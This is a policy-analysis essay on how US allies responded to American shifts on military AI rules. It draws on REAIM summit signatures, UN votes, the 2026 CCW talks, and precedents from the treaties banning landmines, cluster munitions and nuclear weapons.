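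Competition with China helps explain the direction of US policy. The International Centre for Defence and Security names it as the driver, and Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race. AI models also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, which would have pressed any president to update rules written for older systems. A different administration might well have moved faster too, but it would probably have kept more of the earlier language on responsible AI.

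The war in Ukraine better explains what the allies did. It made European governments spend more and showed them what cheap drones could do. Britain would probably be investing heavily in autonomous systems whoever governed the United States, so its rising investment and slow progress on safeguards are weak evidence that it is following Washington.

The capability gap may not have caused the American retreat, but it can spread that retreat to allies that never chose it, including through the software they use. The Pentagon now treats delivery of new models within 30 days as a main criterion when it buys AI, so suppliers have a reason to release updates quickly. If a supplier updates a product every two months and a smaller ally needs six to test each version, that ally must either stay about three versions behind or accept updates it has not fully tested. NATO's use of Maven could expose many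 allies to this choice. "Any lawful use" could have a similar effect if a supplier removes limits for the Pentagon and sells the same version abroad.

Changes in American policy can also affect allies politically. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their relationship with Washington find it harder to sign statements that a great power might oppose. Only 35 states endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, compared with about 60 for each of the previous two. This effect does not require shared software, so it could influence a country with its own AI industry if that country still relied on American troops.

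Comparing allies is one way to test these explanations. If dependence spreads the retreat, allies that use American systems should loosen their rules more than those that do not. If the war is the cause, countries near Russia should loosen theirs most. Poland is a poor test because it both borders Russia and has bought Maven. Britain and France are a better comparison because they are similar in size and neither borders Russia, but Britain relies much more on American military technology.

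This comparison does not yet settle the question. Britain has kept its rules on paper, and nobody has published an assessment of French safeguards comparable to Cole and Wilkinson's. The free-riding theory predicts a burst of new rule-writing, but there is little sign of one, although the EU's white paper is a small step in that direction. It is early to expect more, since the Pentagon took 15 months to agree on just five principles. The next edition of Directive 3000.09 should give researchers a clear date to work from. If Britain then relaxes its rules and France does not, dependence will seem the more likely cause. If both relax theirs, the war or the technology will be a better explanation.

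## Do smaller allies accept, free-ride on or resist American AI rules?

Governments have already taken public positions on military AI by signing declarations and voting at the United Nations. The United States reversed some of its positions in 2025 and 2026, so these signatures and votes can show which allies moved with it. The next edition of Directive 3000.09 will be another test of how allies react to Washington.

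### What each response would look like

An ally accepts American rules if it adopts their wording and votes as Washington votes. It resists if it refuses American systems, as France and Germany did when they opted out of NATO's Maven purchase, or if it backs rules that Washington rejects. Free-riding is harder to see because it consists of things a government doesn't do. An ally might deploy an American program based on American tests without running its own, or sign a list of principles and never apply them.

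All of these signs have other possible explanations. Two governments may vote alike because they agree, and a ministry that turns down Palantir may want the contract to go to a domestic company. Signatures and votes also commit governments to little, since neither summit documents nor General Assembly resolutions are binding.

An ally's response to a change in American policy is better evidence of its motives than its position at any one time, as with defence budgets. Until 2025, an ally that supported voluntary principles on military AI was agreeing with Washington, so its support did not show whether it was following or had reached the same view itself. Washington has since turned against several such texts. An ally that drops them too was probably following, while one that keeps them probably had its own reasons. The change also makes "accepting American rules" ambiguous, because an ally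 that still quotes the Pentagon's 2020 principles is keeping to a position that Washington has moved away from.

### Who signed at the REAIM summits

More than 50 countries endorsed the call to action from the first REAIM summit in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the blueprint from the second in 2024, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first. Neither endorsed the third, *Pathways to Action*, which 35 of the 85 governments at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed on 5 February 2026.

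Governments kept signing after the summit. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and by July the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 names. Support was still down by about 15 countries from the Seoul summit of 2024, though the first count had suggested a drop of 25.

These totals greatly understate support among allies. The July list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Those 28 countries make up more than 60% of the signatories. The United States declined to sign, and the other NATO members missing from the list were Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

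The seven smaller allies on that list may have held back to avoid annoying Washington. This explanation works only if they signed in 2023 and 2024, when Washington did, because a government that never supported a REAIM document cannot have withdrawn its support to please President Trump. The published totals do not show whether they did.

The document required little of its signatories. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing, and the Pentagon had accepted most of these by 2020. RSIS found that the document adopted only two of the five core recommendations made by the summits' expert commission, leaving out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts to spread knowledge. The 24 allies therefore disagreed with Washington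 much more about whether to sign a common text than about what the rules should be.

### Votes at the United Nations

Every year since 2023, countries have voted on a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it added two days of consultations in New York. In 2025 it went a little further and called on the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

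The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2024 figures come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The positions of individual countries are from the committee vote in 2023 and the full Assembly's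 vote in 2025. A dash marks a detail missing from these tallies.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | NATO members abstaining | Co-sponsors among the allies discussed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | For | Türkiye | – |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | – | – | Belgium, Croatia, Norway, Philippines |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Poland, Türkiye | Belgium, Philippines |
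| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – | – | – |

In 2023 the American delegate supported the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons but warned against any parallel process that would weaken the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2025 the United States voted against that year's resolution, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. No other NATO member voted against it, nor did Japan, South Korea, Australia or the Philippines. Poland and Türkiye abstained, and the rest of these allies either voted for the resolution or were among the 16 UN members that did not vote.

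Türkiye was not following Washington, since it also abstained in 2023, when the United States voted in favour. It makes and exports armed drones, so it has more to lose from limits than most allies, but it could still sign the REAIM document because that document forbids nothing. Poland's motives are less clear. It did not abstain in the 2023 committee vote but did in the full Assembly in 2025, which could be a move towards the American position. However, abstentions in the committee rose from 8 to 13 in 2024, while Biden was still president, and fell back to 8 in 2025, which suggests that governments were not abstaining mainly to please Trump.

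A second resolution, on military AI in general, offers a cleaner comparison. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored it. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but against this one in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's explanation that the resolution risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Poland and Türkiye did not abstain this time, and no other NATO member voted against it.

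The division was different on nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Assembly also demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain and France voted against, as did the United States and Russia. Dependence on Washington cannot explain the French vote, because France builds its own missiles and warheads. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which fits the idea that restraint is most burdensome for countries that have the weapons to be restrained. The vote does not mean that Britain or France wants a machine to launch missiles, since the resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, language that nuclear powers tend to dislike.

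Resolutions on autonomous weapons have won large majorities partly because their wording is mild. Stop Killer Robots complained in 2024 that a few heavily armed states had demanded changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope. A government could vote for it without accepting any limit on a weapon it wanted. The votes are therefore stronger evidence that allies would stay in discussions if Washington left than that they would accept a treaty.

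### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments came closer to real limits in the CCW's expert group. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and drafted a "rolling text", a set of possible treaty elements that it revised after each session. According to the campaign group Article 36, the draft rules were meant to ensure "appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American wording with the campaigners'.

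In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was good enough to start negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) then submitted this position as a working paper on behalf of 44 states. Four newcomers, including Hungary, brought the group to 46 that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Article 36 counted France, Germany and 12 other NATO members among the supporters. Britain did not join, although it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum for the subject.

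Joining this group was a bolder step for an ally than signing the REAIM document, because negotiations might lead to limits on weapons it could otherwise buy. But the expert group's mandate did not say whether the result would be binding, so a government could be ready to negotiate without wanting a ban. That may explain why France joined, even though it had earlier opposed talks on a treaty to ban such weapons in advance.

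By 4 September 2026 there were 76 supporters, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which keeps this count for the campaign, also tracks who speaks at the meetings. In March 2026, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Türkiye each made five or more statements. In the last session, in late summer, only South Korea, Russia and the United States spoke ten or more times. These allies did not leave the drafting to Washington, but speech counts don't show what each country wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends With Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, two of the most frequent speakers, for weakening the group's final report. The report still affirmed that compliance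 with international law requires human control and judgment.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven countries that proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The others were Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

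Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The proposal began the week as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed it. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the supporters tried calling the result a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, reportedly to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",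 and by half past three both had been removed.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do it, and governments will not decide whether the instrument is binding until they have drafted it. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

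The United States and Russia were not equally responsible for the outcome. Løvold describes them as gradually weakening the text together, but Russia refused the word "negotiate" at the end. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes activists who blamed both countries for blocking stronger language, but it also says advocacy groups complained of obstruction largely by Russia. According to Jurist, the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of immediate prohibitions. It had declined to sign REAIM's voluntary principles nine months earlier.

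When a treaty requires consensus, governments that privately dislike it can free-ride on someone else's veto. Suppose a government would gain 3 if the treaty failed but would lose 1 in reputation by objecting publicly. If it expects Russia to object anyway, it gets 3 by keeping quiet and 2 by speaking up. A veto is therefore a best-shot good for these governments, since one objector is enough for all of them. Some of the allies that stayed silent or offered mild support in Geneva may have been in this position, but it is impossible to know how many, or how hard the United States would have resisted if Russia had not taken part.

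Belgium is the exception. It co-sponsored the 2024 and 2025 resolutions, co-submitted the working paper and then put its name to a proposal that the United States opposed, risking American displeasure. No single country could block a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as the landmine and cluster munitions treaties were, so such a treaty would show how many others are prepared to take the same risk.

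### Why do some allies resist and others hold back?

Smaller allies that border Russia were more likely than the others to be missing from the July REAIM list. Six NATO members other than the United States have a land border with Russia: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Four of the six are missing, compared with 3 of the other 25. If the seven absences had fallen at random among the 31 smaller allies, the chance of four or more landing in the border group would be about 1 in 70. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Baltic states often coordinate their foreign policies and so may have made one decision rather than three. Finland and Norway are on the list despite bordering Russia, and Norway also co-submitted the paper calling for negotiations.

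A country threatened by Russia may refuse to sign because it wants to keep every weapon available, or because it needs American protection too badly to risk a quarrel. The first motive would lead a government to avoid texts that point towards a treaty and sign harmless ones. The Baltic states did nearly the reverse. They did not oppose or abstain on the 2025 resolution pointing towards negotiations, but they did not sign the REAIM document, which forbids nothing. Poland's behaviour is more consistent with the first motive, since it abstained on the resolution about weapons but not on the one about military AI in general.

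Diplomatic caution explains the Baltic pattern better. According to Dawn, several delegates in A Coruña said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. RSIS adds that the summit came shortly after alarm over a possible American annexation of Greenland. A country is easier to notice as one of 35 signatories than when it votes with 166 others at the UN. Caution might also fade once others have signed without visible penalty, and ten more countries did sign between February and July.

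This explanation has two difficulties. Denmark, which had more at stake over Greenland than any other ally, signed. Also, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit, told reporters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. If so, those governments would have hesitated over this text even if transatlantic relations had been good.

Dependence on American protection does not reliably predict whether allies follow American AI rules once the Asian allies are included. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, hosts many American troops and belongs to no regional alliance like NATO, but it helped to found REAIM and sponsored the UN resolution that Washington voted against. It also signed the Spanish document, as did Japan and Australia. The Philippines went further by co-sponsoring the autonomous-weapons resolution in 2024 and 2025. According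 to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, its delegate regretted deletions from the draft but accepted it as a possible balance between different positions. The Philippines could be an example of allies with less military AI offering more restraint, since it has few such weapons to give up. Australia, Japan and South Korea have larger arms industries, and their support has centred on principles rather than prohibitions.

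Britain and France are again the most useful comparison. Both signed the REAIM document and opposed the nuclear resolution. They disagreed in Geneva, where France was ready to negotiate but Britain, which depends more on the United States, was not. Dependence may therefore matter only when a rule might restrict weapons, but one pair of countries is weak evidence, and Britain may think existing law is enough.

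Public opinion does not explain the allies' different positions either. In the survey cited by Konaev and Chahal, opposition to lethal autonomous weapons was about as high in South Korea as in Germany. Germany joined the group that was ready to negotiate, while South Korea had earlier opposed talks on a ban. Although opinion has not determined what governments are willing to sign, it may limit what they will say in public, which would help to explain why so few allies vote against these resolutions.

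Horowitz and Kahn see an opportunity for the middle powers that created REAIM, and argue that they should carry it forward without worrying much about whether the great powers take part. RSIS is more doubtful. The Spanish summit ended with no agreement to hold a fourth summit, and a host would have to be willing to go ahead without Washington or Beijing.

### Who tests?

Signatures show that most allies have not followed Washington away from common principles, but not that they apply those principles. An ally that promised "robust testing" in A Coruña and then fields American software without examining it is resisting American rules in diplomacy but free-riding on them in practice.

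Public evidence on how allies test military AI is very poor. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have each created a government institute to study or test advanced AI models, so they have experts. But these institutes deal mainly with general-purpose civilian models, and a ministry that wants to know whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor needs a firing range, footage of real vehicles and access to the drone's software. France's procurement agency has its own test ranges for weapons. No public register shows which allied defence ministries can test the AI they use, how many programs they have tested or what they found. For most smaller allies, including the Baltic states, there are no data from which to judge free-riding.

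A full list of testing bodies would not be enough to show which allies are free-riding. Suppose an army uses ten AI programs, eight American and two of its own, and tests only its own two. It has tested just 20% of what it uses, but it may have done all the detailed testing it could if its contracts give it no access to the inner workings of the other eight. It could still try the American programs on its own terrain, so free-riding is better judged by the share of possible testing an army carries out. Nobody could work out that share unless ministries published their contract terms as well as the number of tests they run.

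The closest to direct evidence is the International Centre for Defence and Security's observation that European governments assumed American weapons would follow the agreed principles. Cole and Wilkinson's call for mandatory testing is weaker evidence, and suggests that Britain's rules do not always require testing. Neither is a measurement of how allies respond to American rules.

NATO's planned test network would not necessarily encourage free-riding, since one well-equipped centre can serve many armies. Whether it did would depend on who paid for it. If members financed the network by fixed percentages, as they do for common pipelines, a small ally that used it would pay its share. If the United States or a few large members supplied most of the ranges and engineers for free, the others would have the incentive to free-ride that Olson and Zeckhauser described, and would probably do less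 testing of their own.

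## Have allies kept weapons bans that the United States rejected?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may eventually give up on reaching consensus in Geneva and write one elsewhere. The United States would probably stay out, since Le Poidevin (2026) described American and Russian opposition to international rules in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Any ally that joined would have to follow a rule that the United States had rejected. Allies have already had to decide whether to join such treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

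The table counts today's 32 NATO members. The landmine figures come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the campaigns for the first two bans. The cluster munition figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Emerging Challenges to the Convention on Cluster Munitions intersessional meeting* (2025).

| Ban | Adopted | In force | NATO members before withdrawals | After withdrawals | Clause on fighting beside non-members |
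|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | September 1997 | March 1999 | 31 | 26 | No |
| Cluster munitions | May 2008 | August 2010 | 24 | 23 | Yes, Article 21 |
| Nuclear weapons | July 2017 | January 2021 | 0 | 0 | No |

### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, so nobody chooses the victim. In that respect it is more like an autonomous weapon than most older arms are. The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer these mines. Every NATO member except the United States joined, though Finland and Poland only in 2012. Japan, Australia and the Philippines also joined, but South Korea did not.

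President Clinton championed a ban on anti-personnel mines early on but kept the United States out of the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that its forces still needed mines in Korea. Even so, the country came close to following the treaty. Amnesty International USA noted in 2020 that the United States had not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002, and had exported none since 1992 and produced none since 1997. The United States also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

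The treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint, because the last large-scale use and the end of exports both came before it. President Obama's policy is better evidence that the ban influenced Washington, because it adopted much of a rule that allies had accepted without the United States. According to the Stimson Center, Obama promised that outside the Korean peninsula the United States would not use these mines or help others break the treaty, and that it would work towards joining.

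President Trump reversed this policy in 2020, allowing the use of "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, anywhere in the world. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* criticised the change for isolating the United States. President Biden again limited anti-personnel mines to Korea in June 2022, but in November and December 2024 he announced two transfers of them to Ukraine.

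In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again removed the geographic limit (Department of War, 2025). Senior regional commanders may now authorise non-persistent mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. Hegseth argued that mines let outnumbered troops slow an enemy and steer it towards concentrated fire, and that self-destruction protects civilians afterwards. The treaty bans these mines too, however soon they self-destruct.

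The landmine treaty forbids members to assist anyone in a banned act, but has no clause on joint operations. Canada and Australia, among others, declared when they joined that merely taking part in an operation with a country that used mines would not count as assistance. Allies rarely had to test this reading because the United States held back from using mines. Under Hegseth's policy, an allied brigade could end up defending a position behind an American minefield that its own law forbids it to lay.

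### The cluster-munitions ban and Article 21

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill for years. NATO's air war over Kosovo helped build the case against them, and Human Rights Watch documented the deaths of five children there who handled unexploded American bomblets. Field evidence also cast doubt on manufacturers' tests. After Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid found that around 10% of bomblets failed to explode and that 25% of the self-destructing kind did not work as intended. Hegseth's case for self-destructing mines depends on similar devices, although his policy adds a second safeguard.

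The cluster munitions ban had less effect on the United States than the landmine ban did. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia also voted against it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

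When governments negotiated the ban on cluster munitions, American allies wanted to know whether their officers could still serve beside American forces that carried the weapon. Article 1 forbids members from ever assisting with a banned act. Article 21 allows them, "notwithstanding" Article 1, to take part in military operations with non-members that might commit such acts. A member still may not use or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. Article 21 also requires members to encourage other states to join the ban and to discourage them from using the weapon.

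The case that Article 21 saved the treaty rests largely on Britain. In a House of Lords debate in June 2025 (Hansard, *Cluster Munitions Convention*, 2025), Lord Godson credited an earlier Labour government with obtaining the clause. Another peer, who had been at the Dublin negotiations, recalled that Gordon Brown's decision to accept the ban had "opened the door to other countries following suit". The minister, Lord Collins, said that British forces had since fought effectively alongside allies outside the treaty. British law also gives soldiers a defence against prosecution in such operations. Without it, a British officer on a joint staff might face a criminal charge because an American pilot had dropped cluster munitions.

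The claim that Article 21 saved the treaty is a judgment that cannot be tested. Most NATO members joined the treaty, but most had already joined the landmine ban, which has no such clause.

Critics argue that the clause could let members help with cluster munition attacks in almost every way short of firing the weapons. Common Dreams (2009) published a warning that, on the reading some governments favoured, a member's soldiers could refuel vehicles carrying cluster munitions, identify targets for them or even call in the strikes. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024) accepts that members may take part in joint operations, but says they may not plan cluster attacks, store or transport a partner's cluster munitions, or agree to rules of engagement that permit their use. It argues that a treaty requiring members to discourage the use of these weapons cannot sensibly let them assist with it.

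More than three dozen members agree that Article 21 does not cancel the ban on assistance, but the United Kingdom still reads the article more broadly. In July 2026 the United Kingdom (2026) objected to draft wording for the treaty's review conference that it thought undermined the article. The article's ambiguity probably helped both groups join the treaty, but it left them with different obligations in practice.

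In 2008 Britain said it would seek the removal of foreign cluster munitions from its territories. By December 2009 Washington had judged its stocks there to be more than its planning required, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*. Britain was therefore asking the United States to remove weapons it had little need for.

German law forbids anyone to move cluster munitions through the country, but this ban became harder to uphold once Ukraine needed shells. In July 2024 a German television report quoted a US Army spokesperson confirming that American cluster shells had left a base at Miesau and crossed Germany and Poland on their way to Ukraine. The defence minister and other officials said they could not confirm that the shells had been there. A smaller ally's ban may therefore fail to stop the United States from using its territory, even if the ally's own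 forces fully comply.

Members of the treaty banning cluster munitions have kept the ban in their own forces. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since the treaty's adoption. But in August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, through companies including one from Bulgaria. Bulgaria is a member, so its government may have to decide whether the company's role breaks the treaty's rules.

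### The nuclear ban

For NATO, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further than the other two bans. It forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, or encourage others to commit a banned act. It also requires members to remove foreign nuclear weapons from their territory, a duty that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) tracks country by country. The United States bases nuclear bombs in several European countries, including the Netherlands.

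In October 2016, shortly before a UN committee voted on whether to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against the negotiations rather than abstain, and to stay away from any that took place. It warned that a ban could interfere with nuclear planning, the basing of weapons and the cooperation that makes deterrence credible. Most allies voted against.

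The Netherlands abstained in the 2016 UN vote to start negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. Campaigners had gathered signatures for a national ban, and the Dutch parliament pressed a reluctant government to take part in the talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations in 2017. That July, 122 countries voted for the treaty and the Netherlands cast the only vote against it. The Dutch government said that the text conflicted with its NATO obligations, had weak verification provisions and could damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

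The Dutch government attended the negotiations against American wishes but also rejected the treaty, so American pressure alone is unlikely to explain the outcome. Governments that believed American nuclear weapons protected them had their own reason to reject a treaty against those weapons. The American paper probably strengthened a position that most of them already held and made exceptions more awkward.

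According to collective-goods theory, an ally might sign the ban and still benefit from American deterrence, because the United States can hardly withhold it. But a signatory could not host the weapons or help plan their use, and it would have to oppose the policy its own defence depended on. A government can free-ride on the guarantee more easily if it stays silent than if it has promised to help abolish the weapons.

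The Philippines and Thailand, two American treaty allies in Asia, joined the ban. Neither hosts American nuclear weapons or takes part in nuclear planning like NATO's. Japan, South Korea and Australia, which openly rely on the American nuclear guarantee, stayed out. Sweden, not yet in NATO, voted for the text in 2017 but later decided not to sign. Countries seem to stay out because their defence policy depends on nuclear weapons, since a formal alliance with the United States does not itself prevent them from joining.

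### The withdrawals of 2025–2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster-munitions ban. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. According to Humanity & Inclusion, Lithuania began to consider leaving after the United States started supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in July 2023. Lithuania's deputy defence minister said that it needed to use every opportunity to strengthen deterrence and defence. Human Rights Watch found this too general to be a military argument, and pointed out that Ukraine's freedom to use cluster munitions had not deterred Russia in 2022.

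Five countries then left the landmine ban, as ICBL-CMC records.

| Country | Left the treaty | Gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | 10 July 2025 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | 20 August 2025 |

The defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland had jointly recommended this in March 2025. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changing security environment.

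Some allies' own officers had recently seen no need to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that the mines were not a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said they were ineffective against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units, and would need constant guarding even in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to leave the convention to defend itself. Three months later its defence minister recommended leaving. Russia is unlikely to have become much more dangerous to Estonia in that time. Doubts about American protection after Trump's return, and a wish to act with neighbours, may explain the timing better, although ministers can also judge risks differently from generals.

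The treaty's withdrawal rules gave governments a reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the departing country is at war. Suppose that leaving would do 2 units of harm to a government's reputation and that having mines in a war would bring 10 units of benefit. If the government could leave on the day of an attack, it would stay until then. Because it cannot, leaving in peacetime is worthwhile once it thinks the chance of war is above 20%. A clause meant to hold members to the ban in wartime can therefore lead the most threatened ones to leave beforehand.

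Ukraine, which had stayed in the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines, tried to suspend it in July 2025. The other members said the treaty does not allow suspension, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply.

Allies mildly criticized the countries that left the bans. Belgium, Britain, Canada, Germany, Norway and Spain were among at least 22 members that expressed concern about the landmine withdrawals. In private, the response was softer. Lithuania told Human Rights Watch that some allies had shown understanding of its exit from the cluster ban, and the five countries leaving the landmine ban reported similar messages from NATO allies. In June 2025 the British government told Parliament that it shared concerns about security in the region (UK Parliament, 2025). Governments that wanted to defend the bans also wanted to support the allies most exposed to Russia.

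The withdrawals reverse years of disarmament. Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million by 2016, according to ReliefWeb. Finland, Poland and Lithuania now plan to produce new mines. Critics think the military gain is too small to justify the risk to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries worldwide in 2025. Most of the recorded harm in recent years has been in countries such as Myanmar and Syria, so the figure does not measure the harm a fenced Finnish minefield would cause.

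### Which bans lasted?

The threat from Russia predicts withdrawals from the landmine ban very well. Five of the six smaller NATO allies that border Russia left, and none of the other 25 did. If the five withdrawals had been distributed at random among the 31 allies, the chance of all five being in the border group would be about 1 in 28,000. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because four of the governments decided together, but it is still much stronger than the evidence for any link between location and signatures on military AI.

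Norway is the exception, having kept the bans on both landmines and cluster munitions despite its border with Russia. Its foreign minister called Lithuania's exit from the cluster treaty regrettable, according to Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Norway's border is short and lies in the Arctic, so mines may matter less there than along Finland's much longer one. Norway also hosted the final negotiations on the landmine treaty and began the diplomatic process that led to the cluster ban, so it has more reputation to lose by leaving.

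American policy predicts the withdrawals less well. The United States always rejected the landmine ban, yet nearly every ally kept it for more than 20 years. When Trump loosened the American rules in 2020, no ally left. In 2025 all five governments gave notice before Hegseth's memorandum, while Biden's stricter policy was still formally in force, so they were not copying a new American rule. But American transfers to Ukraine had already made landmines and cluster munitions look more acceptable. The transfers and the fear of Russia came from the same war, so their effects are difficult to separate.

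Whether allies keep a ban also depends on how much they need the weapon. Lord Collins said that Britain had developed alternatives to cluster munitions and had lost no military capability by giving them up. Most allies outside the cluster munitions ban are close to Russia or, like Greece and Türkiye, have long armed against each other. No ally whose defence relied on nuclear weapons joined the nuclear ban. The three treaties support the limited generalisation that allies can keep a ban without the United States when they have good substitutes for the weapon and feel safe, but are likely to reconsider when an attack seems possible.

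This pattern is based on three treaties and one major war in Europe, so it may not hold in every case. The reasoning also becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon matters is that governments refuse to give it up. The military assessments from Latvia, Estonia and Finland avoid that problem, but they count against the pattern, because those countries left the landmine ban even though their own forces had seen little need for mines. A government's fears may influence its decision more than whether its army would use the weapon.

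### How AI differs from mines and bomblets

The landmine treaty covers mines designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and a soldier can usually tell whether an object fits that description. Governments have no comparable agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, and much of the technology also has civilian uses. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes an autonomous version of the Volcano, a dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. A treaty can ban the mines, but the software that steers the vehicle could also steer an ambulance. A ban on military AI would therefore have to forbid particular uses, which are much harder for outsiders to observe than objects.

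Stockpiles also make the older bans easier to verify. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and observers can count mines and watch engineers blow them up. Deleting software proves little, because someone may have kept a copy. A drone that requires human approval to attack may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other.

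A government that limits autonomous weapons only by policy has less reason to drop the limit in peacetime, because it can do so without notice once an attack comes. Finland, by contrast, had to notify every member of the landmine treaty that it was withdrawing, and it must plan, make and store new mines before it can use them. AI restraint may therefore last longer in peacetime than the landmine ban did in the Baltic states, yet protect fewer people once a war begins.

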